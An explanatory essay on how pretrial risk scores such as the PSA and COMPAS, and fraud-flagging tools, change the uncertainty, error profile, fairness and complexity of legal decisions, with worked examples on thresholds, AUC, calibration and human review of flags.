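# Do algorithmic decision tools make legal decisions more or less uncertain and complex?

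## What would count as more or less uncertainty and complexity?

Algorithmic decision tools are software that scores, flags, recommends or drafts as part of a legal or administrative decision. Courts in the United States use them to estimate whether an arrested person will return for trial, and welfare agencies use them to select claims for fraud checks. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on criminal courts, found that most risk instruments now in use rest on older actuarial statistics and that machine learning is rare. An official usually still signs the decision, so the tool is one step in a legal workflow, which runs from the intake of a case through decision to review and appeal.

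Supporters expect the extra step of consulting an algorithm to make legal decisions more accurate and even-handed, while critics expect it to introduce new mistakes and complicate the procedure. The two sides often mean different things by "uncertainty" and "complexity", so we need to define both terms before considering the evidence.

### One bail hearing, run two ways

*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes a randomised trait of bail hearings with and without an algorithmic score, held in Dane County, Wisconsin, from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. In a hearing without a score, the judge must choose between a signature bond (the arrested man signs a promise to return and pays nothing) and cash bail (he deposits money with the court before he can leave). The judge always has a police officer's affidavit about the incident.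 The defence lawyer may add how long the man has lived in the area and whether he has work and family there, usually from an earlier interview with a paralegal. The prosecutor may add something about the arrest or his record. By statute, the judge weighs the risk that he will miss court or commit a new crime, along with his ties to the community.

The version with a score adds several steps. For the data entry, employees of the clerk's office searched online records for the man's age and criminal history. They used what they found to calculate his Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a pretrial tool that researchers built from 750,000 past cases, according to Utah Courts' *Utah Public Safety Assessment Frequently Asked Questions*. The tool has nine factors, among them age, pending charges, earlier convictions and missed court dates. Each factor earns points, according to *How the PSA Works*, a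 page from APPR, the initiative that helps courts adopt the tool. The totals convert into two scores from 1 to 6, one for missing court and one for a new arrest, plus a yes-or-no flag for a new violent arrest. A local formula then compared the scores with thresholds and produced a recommendation. The clerks scored every case, but they gave the judge a printout of the results only if the case number ended in an even digit. The judge could accept, modify or ignore the recommendation. A ruling that departs from the recommendation is called an override. Later readers can also compare the ruling with the printout, which Utah Courts planned to keep open to both sides' lawyers for the life of the case.

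Suppose the man scores 5 for missing court and 3 for a new arrest, with no violence flag. Imai and colleagues gave the cut-offs in a December 2020 draft. Two scores of 4 or less and no flag meant a signature bond, a 6 or a flag meant cash bail of $1,000 or more, and anything else meant a smaller cash bail. His 5 therefore leads to a recommendation of the smaller cash bail. With a 4, the recommendation would have been to release him on his signature, so one old missed court date in a database might change the recommendation the judge reads.

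The 5 is a prediction of how he will behave, based on how similar people behaved. "Small cash bail" is a recommendation, an action that somebody attached to the 5. The PSA supplies only the prediction, as APPR's *Promoting Success* explains, and the county adds the recommendation. Either can change without the other. In June 2011 Kentucky's legislature recommended no money bail for defendants with low or moderate scores on the state's own tool. McKay (2025) reports in *Who decides?* that judges then became more lenient towards defendants just under the cut-off, although the predictions had not changed.

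As in a medical test, a positive case is the unwelcome one, which here means someone who would miss court or commit a new crime if released on a signature bond. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025), a later analysis of the Dane County data, counts cash bail for someone who would have returned to court and committed no new crime as a false positive, and a signature bond for someone who then misses court or commits a new crime as a false negative. The tool and the court can err separately. If the tool recommends cash bail for someone who would have done neither, and the judge overrides it, only the tool has produced a false positive. The error profile of a process is how many errors of each kind it makes and whom they affect.

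The base rate is the share of all cases that are truly positive. In Dane County 29.4 per cent of arrestees missed a court date, 27.7 per cent committed a new crime and 5.7 per cent a new violent one. These figures only approximate the base rate, because some arrestees faced cash bail, and those who could not pay had less opportunity to miss a court date or commit a new crime.

### Three kinds of uncertainty

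People may doubt whether a bail ruling was *correct*. If the judge sets bail and the defendant cannot pay, nobody learns whether he would have come back to court. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because outcomes are known only for people who received one of the possible decisions. Even a correct forecast does not settle whether the ruling was right, since some people would miss court whatever the judge ordered. Bail would not prevent that, yet the scheme of Ben-Michael and colleagues counts it as a correct decision for such a person, a limitation they acknowledge.

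Another kind of uncertainty is about *consistency*, whether the judge in the next courtroom would have ruled the same way. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi divide the ingredients of a judge's forecast into three: recorded facts, which the tool also uses; private information, which is available to the judge but missing from the tool's inputs, such as signs of remorse or a gang tattoo; and noise, such as the judge's fatigue or the defendant's demeanour. Noise alone can make two judges disagree, but so can a difference of values, because a strict judge will accept more false positives to avoid a false negative, and a lenient judge will do the reverse. The review cites studies of asylum and immigration cases that found extreme differences between judges even when cases were assigned at random. Both sources of disagreement look the same to the defendant, but the distinction matters to a reformer because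 better information might cure noise but will not settle a disagreement about which error is worse.

A third worry for the parties is whether they can tell, before the hearing, which rule the judge will apply and which reasons will count. Lawyers usually call this legal uncertainty, and it is a question of *foreseeability*.

A rule can be consistent and predictable and still be wrong in many cases. Before the PSA, Utah judges had to decide on custody with only a description of the arrest, and many fell back on a bail schedule, a list that fixes a sum for each charge. Any lawyer could look up the sum, and any two judges who followed the list would order the same one. According to Utah Courts, the practice also let high-risk defendants with money buy their way out while low-risk defendants without it stayed in jail. The court was arguing for its new tool and gave no figures, but the logic is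 sound. If a score and a judge's discretion replace the schedule, decisions may be correct more often, but lawyers can no longer look up the result in advance.

A tool can also make decisions more consistent but less correct. Suppose the missed court date in the man's file belongs to somebody else. Every judge in the county would see the same score of 5. Without the printout, some of them would never have heard of the missed date, so the judges would have disagreed, and some would have been right.

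A tool can make a decision more or less foreseeable. The PSA's factors and weights are public, so a defence lawyer with the right records can work out the score before the hearing, but not whether it will affect the judge's decision. In the interim Dane County data that Ben-Michael and colleagues tabulate, the judge departed from the recommendation in about a quarter of the cases where the judge had the printout. Anyone who claims that a tool "reduces uncertainty" should therefore specify which uncertainty they mean and what they are comparing the tool with.

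### Complexity

Legal complexity here means how many rules, steps and actors someone must understand to reach, predict or challenge a decision, and how those parts interact. It has little to do with how hard the mathematics is, and the PSA, for example, uses only addition and a conversion table.

A lawyer challenging the ruling in an odd-numbered Dane County case needs the affidavit, the statute and whatever the judge said. In an even-numbered case the lawyer also has to ask whether the clerks found the right records, whether they scored them by the rules, who chose the cut-offs, and whether the judge relied on any of it. APPR's *High-Fidelity Implementation of the Public Safety Assessment* calls for trained assessors, reviewers who rescore a sample of cases, an outside auditor, a protocol for correcting wrong scores and reissuing the reports, and a new local validation every one to three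 years. (The manual forbids "overrides", meaning changes to the score, but judges may still depart from a recommendation.) The tool also has its own definition of a violent offence, which differs from both the FBI's and the state's. Each jurisdiction must translate that definition into a list of local crimes and revise the list when the legislature amends the code. A charge may therefore count as violent under the tool's definition but not under the state's, or the reverse.

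Turning scores into recommendations can also add uncertainty and complexity. APPR's *Guide to the Release Conditions Matrix* asks local judges, prosecutors, defenders, police and others to agree on a grid that assigns a level of release to each pair of scores, before they know how people with those scores behave in their own county. In the places where researchers developed the tool, a 1 on both scales went with roughly 90 per cent success; elsewhere the figure is at first unknown. The guide's sample grids leave out cash bail because there is too little evidence that it works, whereas Dane County's formula recommended it. A score of 5 could therefore mean a deposit in one county and a monthly phone call in another. Exceptions make the grid more complex. For example, a person with no record who faces a first-degree violent charge scores very low, so many jurisdictions add special guidance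 for such cases. The guide warns that exceptions may overshadow the rule.

A fair comparison has to recognize that human judgment also has hidden parts. Judges who set bail claim to consider a wide range of factors, but Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite older research in which judges appeared to rely almost entirely on the prosecutor's recommendation. A lawyer in that courtroom has fewer documents to read but may be arguing against reasons that didn't drive the decision. An algorithmic tool adds steps to the process, but some of those steps are recorded.

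### A yardstick for the whole process

Law and economics, the field that assesses legal rules by their costs and benefits, has a standard way to compare procedures. The better one has the lower total cost:

C = c_FP·FP + c_FN·FN + D

FP and FN are the numbers of false positives and false negatives that remain at the end of the workflow. c_FP and c_FN are the harm done by one false positive and one false negative, respectively. D is the cost of making and correcting decisions, including clerks' time, hearings, appeals, software and audits. Ben-Michael and colleagues use the same sum without D and set c_FN to 1.

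The same score can make matters better or worse depending on how errors are weighted, as an invented example shows. Suppose a thousand hearings produce 120 false positives and 200 false negatives without a score, and 160 and 170 with one. If both errors count equally, the score makes matters slightly worse, raising the total from 320 to 330. If a false negative counts twice as much as a false positive, the score lowers the weighted total from 520 to 500, which is an improvement if the extra steps add less than 20.

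The same weights determine the threshold for ordering bail. For a person whose chance of missing court is p, a signature bond has an expected loss of p·c_FN and cash bail an expected loss of (1−p)·c_FP. A court that wants the lower expected loss orders cash bail when p exceeds c_FP/(c_FP + c_FN). *A Bayesian Model of Cash Bail Decisions* (2021) treats actual bail decisions as a similar comparison. The relative weights can also be worked out from the threshold. *Using Regression Kernels to Forecast A Failure to Appear in Court* (2014) gives two examples: a threshold of 0.33 implies that a false negative is twice as bad as a false positive, and one of 0.75 implies that it is a third as bad. This is why *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) calls thresholds value-laden.

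At Dane County's 5.7 per cent rate of new violent crime, the formula implies that a court would have to regard one missed violent offence as roughly sixteen times as bad as one needless bail order to justify setting bail for the average arrestee on that ground alone. Some people would readily accept that ratio. The calculation also overstates the benefit of bail, because it assumes that bail always prevents the offence.

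A court and a defendant will rarely agree on how much weight to give false positives and false negatives. For the defendant, a false positive can mean jail. In the court records behind *Simple rules for complex decisions* (2017), judges set bail for 31 per cent of defendants, and only 45 per cent of those were eventually released. McKay describes a Kentucky man who could not pay $7,500 and spent 83 days in custody before trial. Even a few days in jail can make someone lose a job or a home, and people in jail are more likely to plead guilty. Judges see little of this harm as error, because nobody can observe that a jailed defendant would have turned up, whereas a release that goes wrong comes back to court as an identifiable case. *Machine Learning Fairness in Justice Systems* (2020) describes the resulting temptation to accept many smaller harms, each borne by a separate individual, rather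 than one large harm that the whole community feels.

They may also disagree about D. Alameda Superior Court's *Program Information* says an automated assessment and report are done within ten minutes of booking, without an interview, and that judicial officers review eligible people around the clock. This saves time for the court and for anyone who goes home a day sooner. But a defence lawyer who has to learn the scoring rules and check the records may find that deciding takes more work than before.

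The yardstick does not measure consistency. Two procedures with the same total error score the same, even if one treats like cases alike and the other's outcomes depend on which judge is assigned. The yardstick captures foreseeability only through D, which rises when parties who cannot predict the outcome fight more hearings. Consistency and foreseeability therefore need to be assessed separately from the sum.

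### Three positions

People who favour these tools argue that human forecasts contain noise and bias, while a formula gives the same answer to the same inputs. A good formula should therefore reduce both errors and the extent to which outcomes depend on which judge hears the case. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find support for this in simulations, some of which suggest that an algorithm could have reduced both crime and jailing. However, these simulations assume that judges always follow the algorithm's recommendation.

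Among opponents, Faddoul, Ruhrmann and Lee (2020), in *A Risk Assessment of a Pretrial Risk Assessment Tool*, studied the PSA as San Francisco used it and objected that courts were delegating value choices to software whose detention recommendations often have a high rate of false positives. The workflow also dilutes responsibility, because the clerk only entered data, the committee only drew the grid and the judge only followed it. There is some evidence for this worry from Kentucky, where the economist Alex Albright, whose study McKay reports, thinks judges became more lenient because the legislature's recommendation would deflect part of the blame if a release went wrong. That shift kept people out of jail, but a harsher recommendation could presumably spread blame just as well.

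The remaining view is that the tools change little. After reviewing the field, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that they have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions, and the Dane County trial found no significant improvement in the judge's accuracy. The trial tested one instrument in one county and its data are interim, so a better tool or more receptive judges might produce different results. But if this view is right, FP and FN stay about where they were, and the economic case for a tool depends on whether it reduces D.

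## Which mistakes does the tool itself make?

Some of the errors that remain at the end of the workflow start in the tool, so we first look at how often a tool would be wrong if everyone followed it.

### From old cases to a score

Researchers who build a risk score begin with past cases whose outcomes they know. A common method is logistic regression, which fits a formula of this kind:

log(p/(1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

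Here p is the chance that someone misses court, each x is a fact such as age or the number of earlier missed dates, and each b is a weight. The computer picks the weights that best fit the old cases. Raising e to the power of a weight gives an odds ratio. If the odds ratio for a pending charge is 2, having one doubles the odds of missing court, other facts being equal. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the PSA's points appear to be odds ratios from such a regression, rounded to whole numbers to make scoring easier. Adding the points loses some precision, because the regression multiplies odds ratios, but anyone can check the sum.

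COMPAS, a commercial tool from Equivant (formerly Northpointe), is harder to check because the company publishes little about how it works. Researchers who tried to reconstruct it found something close to a weighted sum. Simulations have produced mixed results on whether machine learning predicts crime better than older statistical methods, perhaps because there are few hidden patterns to find in a handful of inputs such as age and criminal record.

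The formula produces a probability, and somebody then has to choose a threshold. Suppose a tool sorts 1,000 people, all of whom the court released, into three bands:

| Band | People | Missed court | Came back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 500 | 50 (10%) | 450 |
| Middle | 300 | 90 (30%) | 210 |
| High | 200 | 100 (50%) | 100 |

A court that flags only the high band gets 100 false positives and 140 false negatives. If it lowers the threshold to include the middle band, false negatives fall to 50 but false positives rise to 310. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other, so reducing both requires better information or a better formula.

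The share of correct predictions is a poor measure of such a tool's quality. Flagging the high band gives the right answer for 760 of the 1,000 people, the same number as flagging nobody.

### What an AUC of 0.7 means for one person

Researchers therefore prefer the AUC ("area under the curve"), which doesn't depend on the threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case has a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting as half. A coin toss has an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect ranking has 1. The table has 240 × 760 = 182,400 possible pairs of someone who missed court and someone who came back. The person who missed court is in the higher band in 106,500 of those pairs, and the two share a band in another 51,400. The AUC is therefore (106,500 + 25,700)/182,400, or 0.72.

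Real pretrial tools do about as well as this invented one. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a systematic review of six of them, including the PSA and COMPAS, that found AUCs from 0.64 to 0.73. For sentencing tools, AUCs ranged from 0.57 to 0.75 in studies with more than 500 people and fell as low as 0.42, which is worse than tossing a coin, in smaller studies. A large dataset and newer methods don't obviously help. In *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*, Rambachan and Ludwig (2024) averaged two machine-learning models to predict missed court dates and reached an AUC of 0.69.

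An AUC of 0.72 does not mean that the tool is right about 72 per cent of people. Half of the people in the high band came back to court, so if a judge jails someone because of a high score, there is an even chance that the person would have returned. The score is still informative, because people in the high band missed court five times as often as people in the low band. That may be enough for a county deciding whom to telephone before a hearing, but it is weak grounds for holding a particular person in jail.

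The AUC also doesn't measure whether the predicted probabilities are right. A tool is calibrated if, among people with a predicted risk of 30 per cent, about 30 per cent miss court. Suppose a neighbouring county adopts the tool from the table, and the true rates there are 5, 15 and 25 per cent. The AUC barely changes, to 0.69, but every predicted probability is now twice the true one. A court that set its threshold by those probabilities would flag people whose true risk is below it. Very few validation studies report calibration, according to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi. Courts therefore know roughly how well their tools rank people, but much less about whether the predicted probabilities are accurate.

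### Where new errors come from

Some of a tool's errors come from the records it uses. In *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied more than 22,000 bail decisions by 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas. For each magistrate, they generated a set of simple decision trees (short chains of yes-or-no questions) that reproduced the rulings about as well as any simple tree could. They then looked for rulings that every tree in the set got wrong, and found that these made up between 2 and 33 per cent of cases, depending on the magistrate. They checked the hearing records for a sample of these rulings and found three explanations: a mistake in the data or on a form, charges from outside the county that were missing from the dataset, and details that the magistrate mentioned but no data field recorded.

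The trees predicted what magistrates would do, not what defendants would do, so the study does not measure a risk tool's errors. But a tool that used the same database would score people from the same wrong and incomplete records, whereas the magistrates had often learned what the database left out.

Other errors come from the choice of what to count. A court wants to know whether someone will commit a crime, but validation studies usually count rearrests or new convictions. Many crimes never reach the police, and how many do depends partly on how much policing an area gets. Suppose 20 per cent of the people released in each of two neighbourhoods commit an offence, and the police catch half of the offenders in one and a quarter in the other. The rearrest rates are then 10 and 5 per cent. A tool perfectly calibrated to rearrest would rate the first neighbourhood twice as risky as the second,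 and checking it against more arrest data would not reveal the mistake. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi put more trust in studies of missed court dates for this reason, though court records may not distinguish people who forgot the date from those who fled the state.

A formula can also give wrong scores for a whole group because it omits a relevant difference. The review cites evidence that scoring women like men may overstate women's risk of reoffending. To correct this, the instruments would have to include sex as an input, which they don't.

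A tool can also misjudge people whose situation its designers did not foresee, because the clerk will score them like anyone else. The Harris County magistrates seemed willing to release people without cash bail when immigration authorities had placed a hold on them. This looked odd until the researchers read the case forms and realised that the magistrates expected the immigration authorities to deal with these people. A score built from ordinary releases would treat them as if they were about to go home. Manchanda and colleagues dealt with the problem by dropping cases with holds from their data.

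### Why calibration and equal error rates conflict

Suppose a tool has clean records and measures the right outcome. It will still spread its errors unevenly if two groups have different base rates. Take 100 people from each of two groups and a tool with a single threshold:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 50, of whom 30 reoffend | 25, of whom 15 reoffend |
| Not flagged | 50, of whom 10 reoffend | 75, of whom 15 reoffend |
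| Base rate | 40% | 30% |
| False positives among those who do not reoffend | 20 of 60 (33%) | 10 of 70 (14%) |
| False negatives among those who do | 10 of 40 (25%) | 15 of 30 (50%) |

The tool is perfectly calibrated. In both groups, people it flags have a 60 per cent risk of reoffending, and people it does not flag have a 20 per cent risk. Yet people who would not reoffend are more than twice as likely to be flagged if they belong to group A than if they belong to group B.

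The conflict does not depend on these particular numbers. Call the base rate p, the share of flagged people who do reoffend v, and the share of reoffenders whom the tool misses m. Among N people the tool correctly flags p(1 − m)N. These are a share v of everyone it flags, so it wrongly flags p(1 − m)N·(1 − v)/v. Dividing by the (1 − p)N people who do not reoffend gives:

false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × (1 − m)

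If v and m are the same for both groups but p differs, the false positive rates must also differ, except in trivial cases such as a tool that never flags anyone wrongly.

This arithmetic explains the dispute over COMPAS. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica reported that, among defendants in a Florida county who did not reoffend, black defendants had received high-risk labels far more often than white defendants. The company replied that black and white defendants with the same score reoffended at about the same rate. Both claims could be true. The controversy led researchers to define fairness formally, and they now distinguish predictive parity (a high-risk label is right equally often in each group) from equalized odds (each group has the same error rates).

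The county in the example could equalise the false positive rates by flagging only about 21 of the 50 high scorers in group A, which would bring that group's rate down to 14 per cent. But people with identical scores would then be treated differently, and the tool would miss about 27 of group A's 40 reoffenders, so the false negative rates would still differ. A judge wants a score to mean the same thing for everyone, but a defendant who would not have reoffended still cares about his chance of being flagged.

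Most validation studies examine this question from the judge's point of view. A review of 11 studies, summarised by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, found that pretrial tools performed about equally well across racial and ethnic groups, although three of the studies reported worse predictions for defendants of colour. The review used predictive parity as its measure of fairness, and might have reached a different conclusion using equalized odds.

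### One formula or twenty-one magistrates

People also make forecasting errors, and the gap in overall accuracy between them and the tool can be small. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* describes an experiment in which Dressel and Farid gave 400 online participants short descriptions of real defendants and asked who would reoffend within two years. The participants were right 62 per cent of the time and COMPAS 65 per cent. The participants were probably helped by learning straight away whether each answer was right. In later experiments without such feedback, human forecasts were considerably less accurate.

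The errors differ more in pattern than in number. When Manchanda and colleagues matched similar cases, the same magistrate reached the same result 76 per cent of the time, while two different magistrates agreed only about 55 per cent of the time. One pair disagreed in 94 per cent of cases involving people aged 24 or younger. Yet after the researchers set aside the unexplainable cases, small decision trees could reproduce between 75 and 100 per cent of each magistrate's remaining rulings. Each magistrate seems to follow something like a private formula, and much of the variation in outcomes arises because defendants cannot choose which magistrate hears their case.

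A tool replaces these private formulas with a single one. Suppose 100 similar young defendants would all return to court, and each magistrate has a one-in-five chance of misjudging such a defendant. About 20 face needless bail. Now suppose the designers of a tool had a one-in-five chance of giving youth too many points. Either all 100 defendants get a needlessly harsh recommendation or none do. The expected number of false positives is 20 in both cases.

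A formula's errors still affect people differently from magistrates' errors. If the formula is wrong about young defendants, a young man will face the same error at his next arrest, and a second judge who consults the same score provides no independent check. But a repeated error should be easier to find in the data, and one change to the points table corrects it for everybody, which would be quicker than correcting the habits of 21 magistrates.

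### Why old court records do not settle the contest

It might seem easy to compare a tool with judges by running it on old cases and counting who made fewer mistakes. The selective labels problem gets in the way whenever the tool would have released a man whom the judge jailed, because no record shows whether he would have come back to court. (The opposite disagreement is easier, because if the judge released someone whom the tool would have jailed, the records show what happened.)

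The simplest remedy is to assume that the jailed man would have behaved like released people with the same recorded characteristics. But the judge may have jailed him because of something not in the records, such as a remark in court that he was about to leave the state. In that case, jailed people are riskier than released people with identical records, and the simulation makes the tool look better than it is. *Algorithmic Decision Making in the Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2018) warns that estimates may be badly biased if they ignore such unrecorded information.

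The gap in the data can be very large. In Rambachan and Ludwig's New York sample, 72 per cent of defendants were released before trial, and 15 per cent of those missed court. The share of all defendants who would miss court if released could therefore be anywhere from about 11 per cent, if everyone in jail would have come back, to about 39 per cent, if none of them would have. It would be risky to assume that the jailed resembled the released, since 79 per cent of the jailed had missed court before, compared with 41 per cent of the released.

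In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) narrowed this gap by using the way New York assigns judges. Within a given courtroom and shift, cases go to judges almost at random, so strict and lenient judges see the same mix of defendants. If a strict judge jails 40 people in every 100 and a lenient one jails 20, the extra 20 whom the lenient judge releases show how some of the people jailed by the strict judge would have behaved. No outcomes exist for people whom even the most lenient judges jail, so the researchers tested a range of assumptions about them.

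The omitted payoff problem arises when a judge cares about something that the tool doesn't predict. Suppose a judge jails a man for threatening a witness, though he would certainly have returned to court. A researcher who counts only missed court dates will record a false positive, and a simulated rule that releases him will look like an improvement. The problem is worst in sentencing, where judges also consider deterrence and what punishment the offender deserves. Bail is a better setting for testing these tools because the decision depends mainly on a forecast. Kleinberg and colleagues also checked whether their results held for violent crime and racial disparities, which bail judges might care about too.

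### The New York simulations

With these precautions, the researchers trained an algorithm on arrests from 2008 to 2013. It built decision trees one after another, each correcting the errors of those before it. When the researchers compared its forecasts with the judges' decisions, they found that the judges did worst with high-risk defendants, releasing people with a predicted risk of 75 per cent at nearly the same rate as people with a risk of 48 per cent. Stricter judges drew their additional detainees from across the risk ranking, rather than just from the top. Judges also seemed to give too much weight to the current charge, releasing high-risk people who faced minor charges and treating low-risk people with serious charges as dangerous.

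A second model, trained to predict the judges' rulings instead of the defendants' behaviour, did better at reducing crime than the judges. It reproduced their usual patterns but left out their day-to-day variation. This suggests that the variation, or noise, was part of the problem and did more harm than good.

In one simulation, following the algorithm either cut crime by up to 24.7 per cent without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9 per cent without increasing crime. A city could not have both reductions in full. The main measure of "crime" was missed court dates, although the authors report reductions in every category, including violent crime.

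In *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, Rambachan (2024) reanalyzed the same data under weaker assumptions. Kleinberg and colleagues had pooled the judges, and Rambachan argued in a 2022 draft of the paper that this assumed all judges had the same values and private information. Rambachan instead tested each judge separately. The test takes defendants who share, for example, a race and age group and sorts them by predicted risk. If the people a judge released missed court more often than those the judge jailed could have, the judge ranked them in the wrong order. Under the test's assumptions, neither unusual values nor private information can then explain the decisions.

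At least 20 per cent of the 25 busiest judges in the sample failed this test. That is five judges, or up to eight under other assumptions about what influences a judge's leniency. When Rambachan and Ludwig counted rearrests as well as missed court dates, the share rose to at least 64 per cent. The largest errors all concerned defendants in the lowest or highest fifth of predicted risk, where the judges did not distinguish sharply enough between safe and risky people. Every judge passed in the middle of the range.

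Rambachan and Ludwig acknowledge a weakness in the test, which assumes that unrecorded facts matter to a judge only as clues to risk. A mother of small children may be more likely to miss a hearing, but for the children's sake a judge may also be more reluctant to jail her. The test could then wrongly count the judge's preference as a bad forecast.

How much an algorithm could help depends on where judges make errors. Rambachan's 2022 draft compared judges with an algorithm on a weighted total of missed court dates and detentions, under the least favourable assumptions. Replacing the error-prone judges only at the two extremes of risk never made the total worse and improved it by up to 20 per cent. Replacing them in every case could improve the total or worsen it by up to 25 per cent, depending on the weights. These results support a much more limited use of algorithms than the 2018 figures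 suggest, with the tool deciding the clearest cases and the judge deciding the rest.

None of these numbers comes from a court that used the algorithm. The tools courts have are mostly simple points tables, and in Dane County the recommendations of one such tool, the PSA, taken alone, produced more false positives than the judge's unaided decisions. Researchers can drop cases with missing fields, as Manchanda and colleagues did in Texas, but a court clerk has to score everyone in custody. New York changed its law in 2019 to restrict when judges may set bail, so an algorithm trained on older cases would have learned from decisions made under different rules. The simulated judges also follow every recommendation, which Rambachan and Ludwig assume only as a "thought exercise".

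## What happens to the errors when a person reviews the tool's output?

In practice, an official reads the tool's output before deciding. The official corrects some of the tool's errors, leaves others in place, and adds new ones. The result depends on how good the official's judgment is and on the rule for settling disagreements between the official and the tool.

### Three ways to combine two opinions

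Suppose a welfare agency has 10,000 claims, of which 500 are fraudulent. A tool flags 80 per cent of the fraudulent claims (its true-positive rate, t) and 10 per cent of the honest ones (its false-positive rate, f). A caseworker who reads the files without the tool suspects 70 per cent of the fraudulent claims (h) and 15 per cent of the honest ones (g). The tool alone would miss 100 fraudulent claims and wrongly flag 950 honest ones, while the caseworker would miss 150 and wrongly suspect 1,425.

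Assume for now that their errors are independent. This means that the caseworker is no more likely to suspect an honest claimant whom the tool flagged than one whom it didn't, and the same goes for fraudulent claims. The chance that both suspect a claim is then the product of their separate rates, and the claims fall into four groups (rounded to whole cases):

| Who suspects the claim | Fraudulent | Honest | Share fraudulent |
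|---|---|---|---|
| Tool and caseworker | 280 | 143 | 66% |
| Tool only | 120 | 808 | 13% |
| Caseworker only | 70 | 1,283 | 5% |
| Neither | 30 | 7,268 | 0.4% |

If an agency acts only when both the tool and the reviewer flag a case, it acts on the top row. Its true-positive rate is t·h, or 56 per cent, and its false-positive rate is f·g, or 1.5 per cent. It misses 220 frauds and wrongly accuses about 143 people.

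If the agency acts whenever the tool or the reviewer is suspicious, it acts on the cases in the top three rows. A fraud goes undetected only if both miss it, so the true-positive rate is 1 − (1 − t)(1 − h), or 94 per cent. An honest claimant avoids accusation only if both clear him, so the false-positive rate is 1 − (1 − f)(1 − g), or 23.5 per cent. The agency misses 30 frauds and wrongly accuses about 2,233 people.

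Courts mostly use another arrangement, in which the tool advises a person who decides every case. That person may treat flagged and unflagged cases differently. Write h₁ and g₁ for the shares of truly positive and truly negative cases on which the person acts after a flag, and h₀ and g₀ for the same shares without one:

true-positive rate = t·h₁ + (1 − t)·h₀

false-positive rate = f·g₁ + (1 − f)·g₀

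The two stricter rules are special cases of this. If the person never acts without a flag, h₀ and g₀ are zero, and the agency in effect requires the person and the tool to agree before it acts. If the person always acts on a flag, h₁ and g₁ are 1, and either opinion is enough for the agency to act. The use of an advisory tool can therefore drift towards either rule as officials' habits change, while the written procedure stays the same.

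### How the ranking depends on the cost of a miss

The table below adds up the errors, first with equal weights and then with a missed case counting 20 times as much as a wrongful one. The last row describes a reviewer who sees only the flagged claims and confirms 95 per cent of them, whatever the file contains.

| Arrangement | Missed | Wrongly accused | Total, equal weights | Total, a miss counts 20 |
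|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool alone | 100 | 950 | 1,050 | 2,950 |
| Caseworker alone | 150 | 1,425 | 1,575 | 4,425 |
| Both must agree | 220 | 143 | 363 | 4,543 |
| Either is enough | 30 | 2,233 | 2,263 | 2,833 |
| Reviewer confirms 95% of flags | 120 | 903 | 1,023 | 3,303 |

If a miss and a wrongful accusation count equally, requiring the person and the tool to agree is by far the best arrangement, and accepting either opinion is the worst. If a miss counts 20 times as much, as a child-protection office might judge overlooked abuse, accepting either opinion is best and requiring agreement is worst. The tool alone has the lowest weighted total of errors when a miss counts between about 7 and 18 times as much as a wrongful accusation.

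These totals leave out D, the cost of making the decisions. The caseworker reads the 1,350 flagged claims if agreement is required, and the other 8,650 if either opinion is accepted. At the weight of 20, accepting either opinion beats the tool alone by only 118 points, an advantage that disappears if reading one file costs more than about 1.4 per cent of the harm of a wrongful accusation.

### What a review of flags cannot do

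When staff check only flagged claims, they never see the 100 frauds that the tool missed. At best, they clear all 950 honest claimants who were flagged. If they also mistakenly clear some of the fraudulent claims that the tool flagged, even more fraud goes undetected.

To recover missed cases, the caseworker has to open unflagged files, and only about one in 86 of those is fraudulent. In a random tenth of them, the caseworker would find 7 of about 10 frauds and wrongly suspect about 128 honest people.

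Reviewing flags can greatly reduce false positives, but only if the reviewer can tell true flags from false ones. Suppose a weaker reviewer confirms 60 per cent of the false flags instead of 15 per cent, and still confirms 70 per cent of the true ones. Wrongful accusations rise from 143 to 570, and the agency still misses 220 frauds. Only 33 per cent of the people it accuses are guilty, down from 66 per cent with the better reviewer and barely more than the 30 per cent among everyone the tool flagged. The weaker review beats the tool alone only if a miss is less than about 3.2 times as bad as a wrongful accusation.

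A reviewer who confirms 95 per cent of flags, whether or not they are right, adds no information. The effect is the same as discarding one flag in twenty at random. If both kinds of error are weighted equally, this does slightly better than the tool alone, because most of the flags are false and a random discard is more likely to remove an error than to create one. Somebody has signed every decision, but the claimant cannot infer from the signature whether the flag was right.

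### When tool and person make the same mistakes

A careful reviewer can still confirm 60 per cent of false flags. The caseworker's 15 per cent is an average over all honest claims, and the ones that the tool flags are likely to look suspicious to anyone. Suppose he suspects 60 per cent of the honest claimants whom the tool flagged and 10 per cent of the rest. That makes 570 + 855 = 1,425 people, or 15 per cent of all honest claimants. An agency that tested him on a random sample of files would therefore see only his usual error rate.

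The share of honest claims that both suspect is, in general:

f·g + ρ·√(f(1 − f)·g(1 − g))

In the formula, ρ is the correlation between the tool's errors and the reviewer's among honest claims. The errors are independent when ρ is zero, and ρ is about 0.42 for the 60 per cent reviewer.

The official's errors are likely to correlate with the tool's when both rely on the same records, and less likely to when the official has a separate source of information, as the Harris County magistrates had in the hearing.

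Correlated errors weaken the protection that an extra reader provides under either rule. In the example, requiring agreement produces 570 wrongful accusations with correlated errors, instead of 143. If either opinion is enough, wrongful accusations fall from 2,233 to 1,805 because the two lists of wrongly suspected people overlap, but the caseworker and the tool may also miss more of the same frauds. If the caseworker overlooks 60 of the 100 frauds that the tool misses, instead of 30, accepting either opinion leaves those 60 undetected.

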